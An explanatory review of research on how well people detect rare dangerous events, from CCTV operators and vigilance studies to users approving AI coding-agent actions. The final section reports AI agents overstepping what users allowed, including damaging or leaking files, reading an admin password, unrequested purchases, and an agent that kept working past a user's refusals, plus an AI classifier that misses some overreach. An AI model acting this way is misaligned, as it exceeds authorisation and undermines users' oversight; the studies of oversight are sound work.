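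Every group improved as the theft drew nearer. The experienced officers and detectives did best in every phase, and only they beat chance in the first phase on a score that balanced correct accusations against false ones. The students named too few people, while the recruits accused innocent bystanders at a high rate throughout.

Several features of this task might favour experienced viewers. They had minutes of footage instead of 15 seconds, and they had to pick individuals out of a crowd. The thieves were also trying to look normal, which drunks about to start a fight usually aren't, so novices may have had more to learn. Fradera's account gives no percentages, so we can't tell how large the advantage was.

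### Concealed guns and bombs

Experience has helped least when the danger was an object hidden in someone's clothes or bag. For *Skills in detecting gun carrying from CCTV*, Blechko, Darker and Gale (2008) made mock surveillance footage of people carrying either a concealed firearm or a matching harmless object. Eight operators and eight lay people then judged who had a gun. The same researchers report in a later paper, *Potential Applications of Affective Computing in the Surveillance Work of CCTV Operators*, that d′ was consistently below zero for both groups, which means that observers were more likely to suspect people without a gun than people with one.

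The difference between operators and lay people was not significant (p = 0.105), but with eight people in each group, only a very large difference would have been. Observers seem to have been responding to nervousness. They more often suspected people who became more anxious when carrying a gun, but that anxiety was unrelated to how well observers could tell when those people were armed, perhaps because people can also look nervous with a bottle under their coat.

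Larger experiments with police officers give similar results. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments by Sweet and colleagues, each with around 50 officers and a similar number of students.

- When the task was to spot a concealed handgun, the participants as a whole scored 0.27 standard deviations above chance.
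- When they had to judge whether one of several people had an unstable explosive device in a backpack, they scored 0.47 standard deviations above chance.
- When they had to say which of two people was carrying the device, they were at chance.

The officers did no better than the students in either of the backpack experiments. In a later study by Sweet and others, the hidden object was a handkerchief, and 50 officers averaged 0.19 on the accuracy score while 70 students averaged 0.51. Scores varied so much within each group that the gap could well be chance, so we can't conclude from it that police work makes people worse at this task.

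### Where does experience help?

In *How robust is the evidence base for the human ability to recognise suspicious activity*, Marchment and Gill (2023) reviewed this research for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), funded by the British government and its intelligence agencies. They screened 7,033 studies and kept 11, seven of which compared experienced camera operators with other people. They conclude that experts and novices did not differ significantly and that accuracy appears to be around chance.

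This verdict fits the camera operators but is too pessimistic in general. Troscianko's observers were right about 70% of the time, where chance was 50%, and experienced police beat novices in the bag-thief experiment, which is on CREST's own reading list. The review compares its results with a meta-analysis of lie detection, in which untrained observers were right 54% of the time overall, 63% when they could only hear the speaker and 52% when they could only see the speaker. In most of the surveillance experiments, people likewise had to judge intentions from pictures alone.

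Adiarte and colleagues searched 14,812 records and included four studies. In three of them, professionals did little or no better than lay people. The reviewers count the fourth, an experiment by Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, as the exception, citing scores of 55.7% for the police and 49.6% for the public. Those scores come from a question in which participants chose the most likely crime from a list of four, and the officers were significantly better at it. On the separate question of whether a crime was coming at all, there was only marginal evidence that the officers were more sensitive.

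Only two of these four studies appear in CREST's reading list, and the scoping review omits both Troscianko's experiment and Grant and Williams's. Two searches on nearly the same question produced quite different small sets of papers, so neither count of studies for and against expertise is a good guide. The experiments suggest that experience may help people recognise behaviour that leads up to a crime, particularly if they have to pick out the right person in time. They give little reason to expect experience to help when the task involves a hidden object.

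Marchment and Gill found some evidence that observers are better at detecting suspicious behaviour in areas they know, and argue that people need to know what is normal in a place to recognise what isn't. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's officers came from the south of England and didn't know the Nottingham streets in the clips, so the test may have left out local knowledge that they would have used at home.

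Accuracy can also depend on the people being watched. According to Marchment and Gill, observers were better at telling innocent from hostile participants when those participants had encountered signs of security during their tasks. Posters or guards might improve detection by making hostile people behave differently, even if observers' skill stays the same.

### Training and time on the job

Nearly all of these experiments compare people who do a job with people who don't, so they can't separate the effects of training from those of experience on the job, or either of these from the kind of person who takes the job and stays in it. Calling the operators "trained" can also mislead. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson cite a 2007 assessment by Darker and colleagues, who found very little formal training in detecting suspicious behaviour. Operators and managers mostly relied on experience. One manager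 said that former shop security guards often made good operators because they had already learned to recognise suspicious behaviour.

Comparing more and less experienced operators is a somewhat cleaner test of the effect of time on the job. Wijn and colleagues did this in 2013, using clips that froze on the last frame, and found no difference. The frozen frame might again have hidden a difference.

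The new recruits in the bag-thief experiment had chosen the same career as the experienced officers, but they made many false accusations. This suggests that wanting to do police work doesn't make people good at it, and may at first make them too eager to accuse. The experienced officers' advantage could have come from their additional training, their years on the job, or less able officers having left the force. The experiment doesn't show which.

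Years in a control room might teach operators little, because they often don't find out whether their judgments were right. An operator who watches a man loiter and then walk away never learns whether he had been planning a theft. If the operator looks at another screen just before a theft, nobody may ever connect the theft to what the operator had been watching. Police officers meet more incidents in person, and Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that this could make them better than camera operators at predicting trouble, though their study included no operators for comparison.

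In a report on reviewing recorded footage, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) recommend training that gives reviewers the feedback they otherwise lack. Trainees should first learn to recognise the target, including in difficult cases. They should then practise on searches like those they will do at work, that contain targets they might miss, and be told when they miss one. The report also lists abilities that employers might look for in reviewers, such as knowledge of relevant criminal behaviour and skill at recognising faces, but says researchers still have to check whether these matter for the job.

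There is very little controlled evidence on training. Only one of the 11 studies in Marchment and Gill's review examined it, and they conclude that behaviour-based training "may" improve the ability to recognise suspicious behaviour. *What works in behavioural recognition?*, a review of 55 articles, makes the stronger claim that reading other people's behaviour is a trainable skill, though it describes the findings as mixed. It mainly covers interviews, where the interviewer can ask questions and listen to the answers, which someone watching a silent screen cannot do.

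A good test would randomly assign some operators to training and measure both d′ and the criterion, because a course that only made people more suspicious would also raise the number of thieves they caught.

### Shared mistakes and shared prejudice

Training can also teach everybody the same mistake. The Reid Method, a police interrogation technique, teaches that liars often avoid eye contact. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson cite experimental evidence that liars hold eye contact more than people telling the truth. Two officers trained in the method would tend to agree on whom to suspect because they had learned the same wrong lesson.

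CREST notes that security organisations also receive offers of "body language" techniques that supposedly reveal hostile intent. A text from about 3,000 years ago similarly claimed that a poisoner would shiver, rub a big toe along the ground and try to leave the house.

Two people who are both quick to suspect a crime can also agree and be wrong. Overall, participants in Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's experiment wrongly predicted a crime in 35% of the harmless clips. If two people's mistakes were independent, requiring both to flag a clip would reduce the false alarm rate to about 12%. If they were wrong about the same clips, the rate would stay at 35%, and the second person's agreement would look like confirmation without improving accuracy.

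The same problem limits what one can infer from the Manchester operators' agreement. If they had all come to regard young men in hoods as suspicious, they would have looked at the same part of the picture and pushed their joysticks at the same time, which is the pattern that Howard and colleagues report. Nothing in the study suggests that they had any such prejudice, but their agreement can't rule it out. If a shared prejudice did lead them all to watch the wrong man, none of them would be watching the rest of the street.

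Experiments that compare scenes leading to crimes with scenes that don't can measure how often observers are right, but they can't show whether observers would have been as suspicious of a different person doing the same thing.

Police records offer a partial check. *Deterring and disrupting terrorism*, a page of research summaries, describes a study that compared 3,488 routine stop-and-searches with 510 carried out under Servator, a British policing initiative. The researchers also compared outcomes by ethnicity and looked separately at searches based on suspicious behaviour alone. If officers search members of one group on weaker grounds, those searches should tend to find less. Overall, the researchers judged the Servator searches more efficient than routine ones. But the overall yield could be better even if officers treated groups unequally, and the searches weren't assigned at random.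 Search records also don't cover the people whom officers let pass, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

A staged test could separate behaviour from appearance more directly. Researchers would film actors of different ages and ethnic backgrounds making the same movements in the same place, then count how often operators flagged each actor. If the operators consistently flagged the same actors more often than the others, their agreement would be evidence of a shared prejudice.

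## Why do attentive watchers miss rare events?

An operator who knows what a theft looks like can still miss one, and is more likely to after a long time on watch, when thefts are rare, when the event isn't the kind the operator expected, or when there are many pictures to look at. Researchers have mostly studied these causes separately, but in a control room they usually occur together.

### Time on watch

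In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in small steps and had to report its occasional double steps. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) say performance had clearly declined after the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15.

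Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why watchers detect fewer events as time passes. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting an event, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they lose sensitivity (d′). A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to favour a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, which came from 42 studies, and the average effect size was 0.71.

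Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these tests produce hardly any false alarms, which can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 4 becomes stricter, and their hit rate falls from 80% to 60%. Their false-alarm rate should also fall, from about 0.08% to 0.01%. But in a test with 500 harmless events, they would probably raise no false alarms either before or after the change. The usual correction counts zero false alarms as half of one, which makes both false-alarm rates 0.1%, so d′ appears to drop from 3.9 to 3.3.

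To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, the other words included names of animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared responses to targets and to these lures, people's criterion for responding still became stricter over time, but their sensitivity no longer fell.

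A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it at each strength. Someone who has lost sensitivity has trouble with faint signals, while someone whose attention has lapsed also misses obvious ones. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method and found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and more lapses. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to a larger dataset and found lapses but no good evidence of a loss of sensitivity. A 2026 paper by McCarley and others, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, also reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

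Klein and Feltmate still don't rule out a loss of sensitivity in some kinds of watch. But if lapses explain many of the misses late in a watch, the watcher may sometimes not be taking in the picture at all, and making the target easier to see won't help much at those moments.

### Depleted or bored?

One explanation for the decline is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. Another is that the task is so dull that people start thinking about something else. This may happen because they gradually lose control over their attention, or because they keep comparing the task with more interesting things to think about and find it less attractive the longer it lasts.

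Mackworth's results fit neither explanation well. A telephone call during the watch could reduce or remove the decline, and it's hard to see how a call would replenish a depleted supply of attention. But urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so they apparently couldn't overcome the problem by trying harder.

Recent experiments suggest that boredom is at least part of the explanation. Lupiáñez et al. describe studies by Drody et al. and Schwartzman et al. in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the growth in mind wandering or media multitasking and the decline in performance. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), sensitivity fell by 1.09 on a standardised scale among people who got no feedback, and by 0.40 among people who periodically learned how they were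 doing. The feedback gave them no rest, so depletion alone can't easily explain the difference. People who got feedback still got worse, however.

Alertness probably matters too. Jumping spiders also respond less as a task goes on, and Klein and Feltmate report that caffeine reduces the decline. They expect no single theory to explain every case, because several causes can operate at once and their importance varies by task.

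### Ninety minutes of surveillance video

Laboratory tasks with pointers and flashes may exaggerate how quickly people tire when watching real footage. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 full-time operators to watch a 90-minute video and detect four types of behaviour. As a group, the operators showed no vigilance decrement (a decline in detection over time).

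The researchers then added 31 novices and divided the operators into generalists and specialists, according to the kind of surveillance they did at work. The performance of the novices and generalists declined. The specialists' performance held steady for the first hour and then improved, which could explain why the average for all 42 operators did not decline.

That is some evidence that the right work experience protects people against the vigilance decrement. But the specialists may have been better at long watches before they gained that experience, and they may have started flagging more items in the last half hour.

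Overall, the 73 participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. An operator whose performance did not decline over 90 minutes could therefore still miss many of these behaviours.

*Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance* looks at signs of disengagement in the same number of operators and novices as they watched 90 minutes of footage from heavy industry. People moved in and out of engagement with the task rather than only losing attention over time, and they differed in how they coped with its demands. Averaging across people can easily hide these shifts, since people who drift off at different times will together produce a smooth curve.

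### Rare targets

People who know exactly what to look for also miss it more often when it is rare. In the best-known demonstration of this *low-prevalence effect*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched simulated luggage for targets, and their miss rate rose as targets became rarer (summarised in Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014, *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*).

| Share of bags containing a target | Share of targets missed |
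|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Mackworth's watchers could see the pointer's double step only as it happened. In screening tasks, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays visible until the searcher moves to the next one. People who miss a rare target in a bag could therefore have looked for longer.

Rarity seems to affect both how closely an object must resemble the target before a searcher flags it and how long the searcher keeps looking before answering "nothing there". Eye-tracking research discussed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects per bag and answer "nothing there" sooner. Some of these quick answers may come from a motor habit, formed by pressing the same button dozens of times in a row.

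*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether rarity changes sensitivity or the criterion. It compared base rates of 40–60% with rates of 1–30%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations (−0.11 to 0.37), which was not statistically significant.

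People who stop searching early look at fewer targets and fewer harmless objects, so their hits and false alarms both fall, much as they would under a stricter criterion. A stricter criterion in these figures therefore may not mean that the searcher saw the target and dismissed it.

Becoming stricter can also be a sensible response to rarity if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose Wolfe's volunteers had wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless bags when half the bags contained a target. With their 7% miss rate, that would give a d′ of about 2.8. If only 1% of bags contained a target, someone with the same d′ who made as few mistakes as possible would miss about 60% of the targets, because 99 of every 100 bags could produce a false alarm. The volunteers missed only 30%. Minimizing total mistakes is the wrong goal for airports, because missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase.

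### Do professionals do better with rare targets?

Professional searchers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments in which US airport screeners and trained radiologists both showed this effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion for reporting a target shifted. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not explain all of the screeners' misses, because people who smuggle weapons also try to hide them.

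The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger shifts, which may mean small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because they didn't report enough data. Most of the low base rates they included were between 2% and 5%, while real rates in cancer screening and airport baggage checks are well below 1%.

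Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the effect when people are told after every trial whether they were right, since many professional searchers get little or no immediate feedback. When targets are rare, people are mostly told that they were right to say "nothing there". The shift in criterion was considerably larger in experiments with this kind of feedback than in those without. Feedback did help in the 18-minute vigilance task, but people there got it periodically, not after every event.

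Without feedback, rarity can even make people flag more items. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. As one category became rarer, they counted more borderline items as belonging to it. In searches for a definite object, removing feedback usually just weakens the low-prevalence effect and hasn't reliably reversed it. But suspicious behaviour has no sharp boundary, so an operator who sees little crime and gets little feedback might start to find ordinary loitering suspicious.

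### The parcel and the pirate

Volunteers searching luggage at least know what kind of thing they are looking for. People focused on a task often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the classic experiment, Simons and Chabris asked 192 people to count the passes made by a basketball team. A person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game, and 46% of the viewers didn't notice.

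Näsholm and colleagues adapted this experiment to surveillance. They tested 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored camera footage and 87 civilians who never had. Each participant watched an alleyway on one screen and described anything threatening aloud, as if to a colleague nearby. While four actors staged a confrontation, an apparent drug deal and a bicycle theft, a woman appeared at the back of the scene for nine seconds and looked straight into the camera. In the version shown to half of the participants, she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder.

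Afterwards, 66% of participants failed to report and correctly describe her. The miss rate was 79% for the pirate and 55% for the woman with the parcel. The researchers had asked 20 other people to look out for one or the other, and all 20 spotted her, so she was easy enough to see.

The parcel figure is more worrying because an unattended parcel is just what the participants should have reported. An operator who ignores a pirate to follow a drug deal may have the right priorities, since a pirate is unlikely to be a security threat.

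Some participants noticed a person but could not tell who it was. One described "a man with a saxophone". The miss rate therefore depends heavily on whether a vague mention counts as noticing, and on whether the rate is based on the questionnaire or on what people said while watching.

| What counted as noticing her | Missed the parcel woman | Missed the pirate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct description in the questionnaire | 55% | 79% |
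| Any mention in the questionnaire | 24% | 54% |
| Correct description while watching | 70% | 89% |
| Any mention while watching | 54% | 60% |

The live descriptions address an old objection, that people see the gorilla and then forget it. If forgetting were the main problem, fewer people should have missed the woman in the live descriptions than in the questionnaire, but more did. Some may have seen her but been too busy describing the theft to mention her, or remembered her only when the questionnaire prompted them. The difference between 54% and 60% was not statistically significant, so the benefit of relevance is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

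Experience didn't help people notice the woman. About 68% of the infantry personnel and 65% of the civilians missed her by the strict questionnaire measure, and the 16 soldiers with more than ten years' experience did no better than the others. However, the soldiers monitored cameras for only an estimated four to eight hours a month, and an alleyway in Britain may have had little in common with what they watched on duty.

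Experience with the thing being watched might help more. In a study by Memmert, people who had played basketball for over ten years noticed the gorilla more often than novices did. But when Drew and colleagues inserted a gorilla into a series of lung scans, 83% of radiologists failed to report it, as did every untrained viewer.

The length of the watch also made no significant difference. About 65% of participants missed the woman in a clip of just under two minutes, and 68% missed her in one of nearly 43 minutes, in which 17 people passed by before the confrontation. This doesn't disprove the vigilance decrement, because the confrontation began about half a minute before she appeared. Anyone whose attention had drifted had time to start watching closely again and become absorbed in another part of the scene.

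### A wall of screens

Those participants had one clear picture to watch. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) cites a survey of 11 control rooms that had between 27 and 520 cameras per operator and displayed up to 175 pictures at once.

Nobody can watch 16 screens closely at once. If an operator looked at each in turn for two seconds, every screen would go unwatched for 30 seconds at a time, and a woman with a parcel could come and go between two looks. The operator may notice some movement on the other screens out of the corner of their eye, but less so when all of them are busy.

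In 1973, Tickner and Poulton tested how well people detected suspicious events in pictures from prison cameras. Participants detected 83% of the events with 4 monitors and 84% with 9, but only 64% with 16, so the miss rate more than doubled between 9 and 16 monitors.

Guidelines often give 16 pictures as the most that one person can watch. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), which reports a literature review for a Dutch research project, cites advice to show no more than 9 when there is a lot of movement and no more than 16 when there is little. The review found many considerations about the number and size of screens but no hard evidence. The task matters too. In one trial the paper describes, ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder of a road and found them more reliably, but somewhat more slowly, in single images than in sets of four.

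In practice, camera operators may seldom look at the wall of monitors. Stainer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two operators in a police control room in Dundee, which had about 100 cameras and a wall of 47 monitors. Each operator also had a single "spot monitor" for viewing any camera they chose. The researchers recorded each operator for 15 minutes in each of three shifts. In every recording, the operator spent more than 90% of their viewing time on the spot monitor. One operator never looked at the wall during the morning or night recordings.

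The spot monitor lets an operator concentrate on one scene, but the operator then neglects the others. When both operators were looking at their spot monitors, they could inspect at most two of about 100 cameras at any moment. Choosing the right camera then matters more than spotting the suspicious person in it. The operators seemed to use local knowledge to choose. For example, they watched some cameras facing nightclubs a lot at night and not at all in the morning or afternoon.

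Expertise may matter most in choosing which cameras to watch. The experiments that found novices as good as operators at judging single scenes didn't test this choice. But operators who choose cameras by where they expect crime are more likely to miss one in an unlikely place. Stainer and colleagues didn't measure how many incidents the operators caught, so we can't tell how well their choices worked.

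The two operators also switched scenes at very different rates. One, with about ten years' experience, stayed on each scene for 62 seconds on average. The other, whom the first had trained, had worked there about two years and switched every 27 seconds. They may have had different habits, or they may have divided the work. Two people and 90 minutes of recordings are too little data to separate these explanations or to show how operators elsewhere behave.

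### The watcher and the stream

Fatigue, boredom and mind wandering are states of the watcher. They can change during a shift while the footage stays much the same, and an interruption may reverse them. The base rate and the number of pictures are properties of the stream, and they can cause misses even when the watcher is rested and motivated. Inattentional blindness depends on both the watcher and the stream, because it requires an expectation about what matters and something in the stream that occupies the watcher. It can happen without fatigue, as the two-minute clips showed.

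The effects of time and rarity are hard to separate, because watchers learn over time how often targets appear. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that watchers begin by expecting too many targets. As they correct this expectation, they flag fewer events and so catch a smaller share of the targets, even if they are no more tired or bored than before.

An experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in 1969 fits this explanation. People saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others, which happened on 2% to 36% of trials. Over time, they needed stronger evidence before they would report a larger disc, particularly when larger discs were rarer, but their ability to tell the discs apart stayed the same. Some of what looks like a vigilance decrement may therefore be the low-prevalence effect developing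 over time.

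## How often do people stop a dangerous action when an agent asks for approval?

In three experiments published in 2026, people who saw ordinary approval prompts stopped about 14%, 45% and 60% of the actions that, by the researchers' standard, they should have refused. They missed the rest even though someone answering a prompt, unlike an operator watching a wall of screens, knows when to decide and which action to judge.

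Most of the data on real use comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Anthropic blames *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep getting prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

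### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Neither percentage measures how many dangerous actions people miss. Suppose 1,000 prompts include five for dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those five and approve 99.5%. A user who refuses 30 prompts has an approval rate of 97%, whether those 30 include all five dangerous commands or none of them.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for single commands. So people don't just approve everything. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and someone may reject one only because they would rather do the job another way. A much larger share of plans than commands may deserve refusal, in which case the rates would differ even if users read both equally carefully.

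The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that fatigue is growing either, because the users who still answered prompts in August may have been a different group. Anthropic had introduced an automatic alternative to the prompts in March.

These rates also leave out every action that never produced a prompt. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

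In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. They judged that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, automatic approval let actions skip the prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (a few cases involved both). People don't post about the dangerous actions they refused, so these counts don't show how often people stop a dangerous action when asked.

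Zhong and colleagues' examples show why reading a prompt may not be enough. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever the script contains. In another example, the task was to replace one word in a file. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displayed a long line of shell script and an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Someone who clicked that option to get one word changed would also have approved later edits of the same kind.

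### How people say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Some look at only one part of the request, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

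Practitioners check risky-looking requests more carefully. About 77% do so when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never grant access to sensitive data or administrator rights, while 98% were more willing to grant read-only access.

That is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it only works if people can recognize the dangerous requests. In the sales example, the agent got the administrator password by reading a settings file. If the approval prompt had shown only the file's name, many of these practitioners would probably have considered the request safe.

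A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees described this approval fatigue as partly boredom and partly deadline pressure. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike and "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing.

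Even refusing a request may not stop the action. One practitioner turned down several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt it had found a way around the refusals. Agents often try another approach after a refusal. The new approach may be harmless, but the person who refused may have no easy way to check.

All of this is self-reported, and people probably overstate how careful they are. About 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully.

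In a larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action. They found that 64% often approve at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully check most or all of the code that agents write, the figure was 61%. About a fifth of respondents said they often approve requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, whereas most respondents in the study by Salerno and colleagues said they would never allow access to sensitive data. The two samples differ, but people may also state stricter rules in a questionnaire than they follow while working.

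Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people much more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear more bad stories and approve more prompts. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, but the finding gives little support to the idea that warning them about the risks will make them read their prompts.

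### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding job in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a command that Anthropic calls "clearly dangerous". Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

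The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode replaces the approval prompts with a language model that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user authorised. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
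| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The table follows from the totals Anthropic gives. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so together the two would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it let through, which suggests that some commands were harder for both to catch.

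Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate for people in this situation is between about 12% and 16%. It is less clear how well this rate applies to real work, because the testers had no projects or data of their own at risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment, as it did in this test. Some testers may have noticed the command and reasonably assumed that it couldn't hurt anything. But they also knew that someone was watching, which might have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

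Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, and this false-alarm rate is needed to calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they refused harmless prompts at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, d′ would be zero. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users do overall, it would be about 0.8. If they refused only one harmless prompt in a thousand, it would be about 2.0, which would suggest that they could recognise danger but were reluctant to refuse.

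The hit rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may well explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly all along, or their tasks may have produced more prompts. Even with random assignment, the low-prevalence effect could lower the hit rate without any fatigue.

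The company also had a product to promote, as it published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become the default for its individual and team subscribers. The result is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the promotion makes it more important to see the list of commands and the full data.

Anthropic's other comparison comes from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own mode and a language model did the grading. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more auto mode sessions for harmless reasons, the share with serious harm will look smaller in auto mode.

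Auto mode did a little worse on real mistakes by agents. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which Claude Code had overstepped, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. A user who had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" would know whether that included overwriting the project's history, provided they read the approval prompt. Anthropic wrote that for people who check every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

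### An assistant that does more than you asked

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and evening chores. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data.

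One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a language model had already approved eight of the required actions, and participants decided on the other ten actions, which included all the overreaching ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and the assistant followed those rules.

| | Overreach actions that reached a prompt | Approved at the prompt | All overreach blocked |
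|---|---|---|---|
| Every action needs approval (34 people) | 238 of 238 | 96 (40%) | 60% |
| A model screens actions first (44 people) | 308 of 308 | 142 (46%) | 54% |
| Participants set rules first (35 people) | 199 of 245 | 133 (67%) | 40% |

The people who decided on every action therefore stopped about 60% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the required actions. Treated as a single reviewer, they had a d′ of about 1.8, so they could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well, but they were more inclined to approve than to refuse.

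The third group set rules in advance, which should have protected them, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They were therefore still asked to approve most of the overreach, and they approved two-thirds of those requests. Selection could explain part of that high rate, because people who had chosen "never" for spending, presumably the stricter ones, no longer saw spending prompts. It can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because that figure includes what their rules blocked. Participants in this group still felt about as much in control as those in the other groups.

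An approval isn't necessarily a mistake. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Excluding the phone call, the group stopped 68% of the overreach. But before the simulated day began, participants had said which actions an assistant should never take, and the third group still approved 24 of the 56 prompts for such actions.

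### Why 14% in one experiment and 60% in another?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has said that an outside auditor may see only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. A short approval prompt gives no sign of trouble, because the recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary. The 20 people who saw such prompts approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and stopped the other 54 (45%).

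| | Testers with a coding job | Supervisors of an everyday assistant | Reviewers of office requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions stopped | 14% | 60% | 45% |
| Harmless actions refused | Not reported | 6% | 8% |
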